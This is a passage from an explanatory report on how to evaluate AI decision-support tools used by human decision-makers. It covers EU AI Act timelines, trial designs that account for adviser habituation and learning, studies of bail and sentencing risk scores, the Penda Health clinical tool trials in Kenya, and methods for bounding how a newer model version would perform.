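These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. The text, which a non-profit reproduces in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives these dates:

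- 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and training
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices
- 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that are already in use when the duties begin, or earlier if their design changes significantly

If the employment service launches in January 2027, it will therefore have until August 2030, unless it redesigns the model after December 2027.

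Under *Article 9* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, developers will have to test a high-risk system before launch against metrics and thresholds set in advance. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, because the Act focuses on providers, it doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of over-reliance.

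The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* requires developers who want a live test before launch to get a plan approved, and it limits the test to six months, with one possible extension of six more. *Recital 141* adds that participants should be asked for their informed consent. A trial with a 12-month outcome wouldn't fit into that period unless the service could keep collecting outcomes after the test ended. The time limit covers only testing before a system goes into service, so it doesn't apply to a random group after launch, although other rules on research and consent may.

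After launch, *Article 72* will require developers to collect data on the system's performance throughout its life. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan. *Article 26* requires organisations that use the system to appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell people that they are subject to its use.

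None of these articles requires a comparison group or proof that people make better decisions with the system. Organisations must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The employment service would need to keep its logs for more than a year to link each recommendation to a 12-month outcome.

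## Measuring the effect after launch

If the employment service launches its model but withholds it for a random group of jobseekers, the difference in employment between the two groups is the effect of giving advisers the model. That effect depends on both the quality of the recommendations and how advisers use them. To separate the two, the service needs to record, for everyone in both groups, what the model recommended, even when the adviser didn't see it, and what the adviser decided. It can then see how often the advice changed a decision and whether the changed decisions turned out better.

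### Jobseekers, advisers or offices

The service has to choose what the lottery picks.

| Lottery picks | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers | Needs the fewest people | Advice on one case changes how the adviser handles the next |
| Advisers | Each adviser works the same way throughout | Colleagues share what they learn, or compete for course places |
| Offices | Keeps the two groups apart | There are few offices, so chance differences between them are large |

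Randomizing by jobseeker is the cheapest option, but it assumes that what an adviser sees in one case doesn't affect her other cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that this assumption often fails. In the paper's models, people's willingness to follow a recommendation depends on how many they have already seen, how many of those called for action, and how often the advice was wrong.

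Suppose advisers pay more attention to the model the more often they see it, so that their adherence is 20% plus 20 percentage points times the share of their cases that come with a recommendation. After a full launch, adherence would be 40% and the gain would be 0.4 × 3.2 = 1.28 points. In a trial that shows the recommendation for a random half of each adviser's jobseekers, adherence would be 30% and the measured gain would be 0.3 × 3.2 = 0.96 points.

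A trial can also overestimate the gain. Suppose advisers tire of the recommendation to send people on the course, so they follow it less often the more they see it. Their adherence is 46% minus 40 percentage points multiplied by the share of their cases in which they see it. In the trial, they see it in 20% of their cases, so adherence is 38% and the trial measures a gain of 1.22 points. After launch, they see it in 40% of cases, because the model makes it for 40% of jobseekers. Adherence falls to 30%, and the real gain is 0.96 points.

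Advisers may also learn from the model and apply this to cases where the software hides its advice. An adviser who notices that the model keeps recommending the course for former drivers might start sending former drivers in the comparison group too. Those jobseekers would then benefit from the model, and the trial would understate its effect.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They prove that randomising single decisions gives a biased estimate whenever outcomes steadily improve or worsen with the number of recommendations someone has seen. In their examples, a longer trial increases the bias because people's habits have more time to develop.

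Randomising cases was less risky in the Swiss refugee trial, where every case came with a recommendation.

If advisers are randomly assigned, each one either always sees the recommendations, as after a launch, or never does, as without one. This requires a larger trial than randomly assigning the people they advise. If each adviser sees 100 people and differences between advisers account for 1% of the variation in outcomes, the trial needs 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 times as many people.

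Advisers in the same office can still affect one another's results. Suppose the course is full, and advisers with the model send 100 more people while their colleagues have to send 100 fewer. If each place raises a person's chance of a job by 10 percentage points, one group gains 10 jobs and the other loses 10. The trial shows a difference of 20 jobs, but the service as a whole has gained none. Giving the model to whole offices avoids this if each office has its own course places.

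### When the effect changes with use

An adviser's first week with a model may differ from her fiftieth. Wang and Baiocchi recommend measuring four effects, which compare advisers with different histories at the same moment. Here is an invented example for people who register in the trial's twelfth month.

| Advisers' history with the model | Jobseekers who find work |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 42.8% |
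| Got it this month | 44.0% |
| Had it all year | 43.4% |
| Had it for 11 months, then lost it | 42.3% |

- The global effect is 43.4 − 42.8 = +0.6 points. This is what a permanent launch would achieve by that month.
- The immediate effect is 44.0 − 42.8 = +1.2 points.
- The habituation effect is 43.4 − 44.0 = −0.6 points, so half of the initial benefit has worn off.
- The skilling effect is 42.3 − 42.8 = −0.5 points. Advisers who lose the model do worse than if they had never had it, which suggests that they have lost some skill.

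A trial that measured only the global effect would report a small gain and miss the chance to recover a bigger one. The numbers don't show why the benefit faded. Advisers may have started accepting every recommendation or stopped reading them, and these problems need different remedies. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people to find out.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. Some advisers always have the model, some never do, some start using it at randomly chosen times, and others have it at first and lose it at randomly chosen times. The design splits advisers into many small groups, so its estimates are noisier. Wang and Baiocchi simulated people who become more likely to agree with an algorithm the more they use it. If long use raised the chance of agreement by 20 percentage points, the new design estimated the global effect more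 accurately than randomising decisions once the trial had about 175 decision-makers. If long use raised it by only 5 points, the trial needed nearly 3,700. An employment service with 100 advisers would probably do better to give half of them the model throughout, though it would then learn only the global effect.

### The person alone, the person with the model, and the model alone

These trials compare people who have the model with people who don't. A service may also want to know whether the model would do better by itself, even if the law doesn't allow it to decide alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how much one trial can reveal about people alone, people with the model, and the model alone.

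Ben-Michael and colleagues study bail hearings, where a judge either releases a defendant on a signed promise to return or demands a cash deposit. They count a decision as right if the judge demands cash from someone who would have broken the rules after release on a promise, or accepts a promise from someone who wouldn't have. The court can tell whether a decision was right only for defendants it released on a promise, a problem known as selective labels.

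The method depends on three conditions. First, a lottery determines whether the judge sees the recommendation in each case, and every case has some chance of either result. Second, the defendant doesn't know whether the judge saw it, so the recommendation can affect his behaviour only through the judge's decision. Third, the recommendation in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. Raji and Liu dispute this last assumption.

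Suppose a court hears 1,000 cases with the advice and 1,000 without it, and the algorithm recommends release for 640 people in each group.

| Judge's decision | Algorithm's recommendation | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 470 returned, 80 didn't | 485 returned, 85 didn't |
| Release | Cash bail | 130 returned, 70 didn't | 105 returned, 45 didn't |
| Cash bail | Release | 90, unknown | 70, unknown |
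| Cash bail | Cash bail | 160, unknown | 210, unknown |

Judges without the advice released 150 people who didn't return, and judges with it released 130, so the advice prevented 20 mistakes of this kind. Nobody knows how many defendants had to pay bail unnecessarily, but we can estimate the difference between the groups because the lottery gave each about the same number of people who would return if released. Judges released 600 such people without the advice and 590 with it, which means the advised judges required bail unnecessarily from about 10 more people. On balance, the advice prevented about 10 mistakes per 1,000 cases.

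This counts both kinds of mistake equally. Someone who thinks an unnecessary bail demand is twice as bad as a missed court date would conclude that the advice made no net difference, because −20 + 2 × 10 = 0.

The trial can only give a range for how the algorithm alone would have compared with the judges who didn't see its advice. As with the bank's loan officers, only the cases where they disagreed affect the comparison. In the 200 cases where only the judge chose release, 130 people returned and 70 didn't, so the algorithm would have made 60 more mistakes than the judge. In the 90 cases where only the algorithm recommended release, it might have made anything from 90 fewer mistakes to 90 more. Overall, the algorithm alone would have made between 30 fewer and 150 more mistakes per 1,000 cases.

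The other half of the trial narrows that range to between 20 fewer and 120 more mistakes. Among the 640 people whom the algorithm would release, advised judges released 485 who returned and 85 who didn't. Apart from chance differences, the 640 people in the unadvised group must also include at least 485 who would return if released and 85 who wouldn't. Unadvised judges released only 470 and 80 of them, so at least 15 of the 90 people with unknown outcomes would have returned and at least 5 wouldn't have.

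### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for release or cash bail. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases.

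When the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions for any of the three outcomes, and the estimates were fairly precise.

The tool alone would have made significantly more unnecessary bail demands than the judge. For new violent crime, its overall share of wrong decisions was also significantly higher. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judge alone if an unnecessary bail demand was weighted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date, and were inconclusive below that. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The data did not favour the tool alone at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

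The researchers also looked for a rule about when to show the recommendation. The best rule for new crimes showed it only for defendants with high scores on all three risks, and would have cut the share of wrong decisions by just 1 percentage point. They also tried the language model Llama 3 as a replacement. Given the same facts about each defendant, it too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is far behind current models, so that result is weak evidence of what a newer one would do.

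The main finding warrants caution because its definition of a right decision depends only on what a defendant would do if released. It ignores whether bail would have prevented the misconduct, so demanding cash from someone who would miss court either way counts as right.

Raji and Liu also point out that only one judge took part, and that the judge saw the score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to be consistent might give little weight to a score that is missing half the time. An earlier analysis of the trial found no carry-over between cases, but its test couldn't detect this kind of effect. The test shuffled the order of the cases, and half of them have a score in any order.

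Raji and Liu then used the trial's data to simulate several judges who respond more to the score the more often they see it. Changing how often each judge saw the score altered its estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, and hardly at all for white men. They assumed how the judges behave, so the simulation shows only that the problem could be large, and it may not have been in Dane County.

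### Risk scores in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation against prison or jail, but judges had the final say. There was no random assignment, so Stevenson and Doleac used two other comparisons, which they describe in a 2019 version of their paper.

Researchers tested whether judges responded to the score by comparing defendants just either side of the cut-off. Those who barely qualified for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still used a lot of discretion, and fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

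To see whether the risk-scoring tool improved results, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who weren't, before and after its introduction. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra change among eligible defendants was the tool's effect. Imprisonment and sentence length did not change on average, because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges pick out the most dangerous people. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, which a short trial would have missed.

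Age explains part of the result. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but judges have traditionally been lenient with them because they see them as less to blame. The tool raised young defendants' chance of going to prison or jail by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. Young defendants' sentences also became 12% longer relative to those of older defendants, compared with 53% in the simulation.

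According to Stevenson and Doleac (2024), strict adherence would have brought the tool closer to its purpose by reducing imprisonment overall, but it would have lengthened sentences for young people. The judges seem to have been unwilling to accept that. Their disagreement with the tool was at least partly about what sentences are for, which a more accurate score wouldn't settle. A developer who saw only the low adherence might have missed this and tried to persuade judges to trust the score more. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier studies, including the New York bail simulation, may have overestimated how many mistakes judges make, because some apparent mistakes come from pursuing other goals.

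Statewide, the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities changed, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score.

### A consultation tool in Kenyan clinics

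Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda and OpenAI tested a tool called AI Consult, which uses a language model to check the clinician's notes during a visit. The clinician makes every decision. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice that she can ignore, and a red one requires her to read a warning before going on.

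*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool at 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated the care from visit notes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

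Several of the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. A more basic problem is that the doctors judged the care from the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians about gaps in those notes. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the treatment. The effect also grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool, so the result is the combined effect of the tool and the encouragement.

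The share of visits in which clinicians' first entries triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that they learned from the tool. If they carried better habits into visits without it, randomly assigning patients would have understated the tool's value.

A later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patients' health. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 of Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. They randomised officers because clinicians could not realistically switch between using the tool and ignoring it from one patient to the next. They still had to exclude 306 patients who had seen officers from both groups.

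The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rates slightly favour the group without the tool, but the odds ratio adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers is 0.77, which favours the tool. The adjustment may matter because the lottery spread the groups unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial can't distinguish a useful benefit from none. The estimated effect is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

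Experts again rated the tool group's notes higher, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. But the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use, treatment of high blood pressure or patient satisfaction. The tool's effect was clearest on the notes, which it works on directly, and hard to detect in patients' health, so a trial that measured only the quality of the notes would have looked like a success.

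Low adherence probably explains some of the gap. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought only 28% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified. Failures were also rare, which left little room for measurable improvement. The tool cost about four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth having.

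### Using one trial for later versions

Michigan Public (2026) reports that the Kenyan tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Korom and colleagues say that stronger models came out after Penda chose it, and the trial's results appeared a year after its last patient enrolled. Penda can't run a new trial for every new model, so it would help to know what the old trial implies about the next version.

An obvious approach is to look at the cases where the old and new versions give the same output, and assume that the outcomes would have been the same. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, point out that this ignores trust. A doctor who has had many false alarms may dismiss a correct one, so the same alert can have a different effect when it comes from a better model. They replace the obvious assumption with three weaker ones:

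1. If two models give the same output for a case, the outcome with the more accurate model is at least as good.
2. There is a neutral output, such as no alert, after which people behave as if they had no model.
3. Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

Suppose the employment service has run a large trial that randomised advisers. The screen shows a message only when the model recommends the course, so a blank screen is the neutral output. The service then builds a new version that is more accurate on past cases. The table gives results per 1,000 jobseekers. The new version wasn't in the trial, so its columns contain the lowest and highest numbers the assumptions allow.

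| Who recommends the course | People | In work, no model | In work, old version | New version, lowest | New version, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 350 | 166 | 175 | 175 | 350 |
| Old version only | 50 | 22 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| New version only | 100 | 44 | 44 | 0 | 100 |
| Neither version | 500 | 196 | 196 | 196 | 196 |
| Total | 1,000 | 428 | 438 | 393 | 668 |

Of the 350 people whom both versions recommend, 175 found work with the old version. At least that many would find work with the new version, because it is more accurate. If it were less accurate, 175 would be the maximum. Advisers would see a blank screen for the 50 people whom only the old version recommends, so the trial's group without a model gives an estimate of their outcomes. No adviser in the trial saw a recommendation for the 100 people whom only the new version recommends, so anywhere from 0 to 100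 of them could find work.

The new version's employment rate is therefore between 39.3% and 66.8%, compared with 42.8% for advisers alone. That range is too wide to justify a launch, but nearly all of the risk comes from the 100 new recommendations. If the service hid those and kept the rest, at least 44 of those 100 people would still find work, bringing the total to at least 437 and the new version's lead over advisers alone to at least 0.9 percentage points. The service could launch it in that form and run a new, smaller trial of the 100 hidden recommendations.

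The upper limit is high because the trial included no model better than the new version. If it had, that model's results for the first 350 people would have capped the estimate. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend that trials include several models of different quality. Doing so also lets the service test the assumptions:

- Where two models in the trial gave the same output, people in the more accurate model's group shouldn't do worse. If they do, by more than chance allows, the first assumption is false.
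- Among people for whom the model gives the neutral output, outcomes should be the same with the model as without it. In the example, 240 of the 600 people with a blank screen under the old version found work in both groups, which is consistent with the second assumption. If only 216 had found work in the group with the model, advisers might have been treating a blank screen as advice against the course.

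Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, think the first assumption rarely holds outside a narrow range of settings, because if people trust an accurate model more, they will also follow it more often when it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that greater accuracy improves outcomes where the prediction is right and worsens them where it is wrong. They also measure accuracy separately for different kinds of patient, since doctors may learn where a model is reliable.

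Their main addition is the assumption that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. This can narrow the range for outputs that nobody saw in the trial. Suppose a new model would warn of pneumonia in 100 patients for whom the old one gave no warning, and 60 of them turn out to have had pneumonia. In the trial, 45 of those 60 recovered, as did 38 of the other 40.

The new model would have been right about the 60, where the old one was wrong, so between 45 and 60 of them would recover. It would have been wrong about the 40, where the old one was right, so at most 38 of them would recover. The total is between 45 and 98, compared with 0 to 100 under the earlier assumptions.

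The trial's results can refute this assumption too. The analyst takes patients for whom one model was right and another was wrong, and compares outcomes between those assigned to each model. If patients did better with the wrong prediction, the assumption fails, which could happen if, for example, doctors tended to do the opposite of what the model suggested. A similar check applies to trust. Patients assigned to the more accurate model shouldn't do worse when both models were right, or better when both were wrong.

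Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests doesn't prove the assumptions. The tests compare averages, while the assumptions are about each individual. Also, an assumption that holds for the models in the trial may fail for a later model.

The method also works best when someone eventually finds out the right answer for every case, and when the prediction doesn't change that answer. A diagnosis usually meets both conditions, but the employment service's recommendations don't, because nobody learns whether a particular jobseeker needed the course, so the service would have to rely on Chen and Oberst's wider ranges.

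Both methods estimate how the new version would have done with the people in the original trial, so, like a replay, they are less reliable when the mix of jobseekers or the job market changes.
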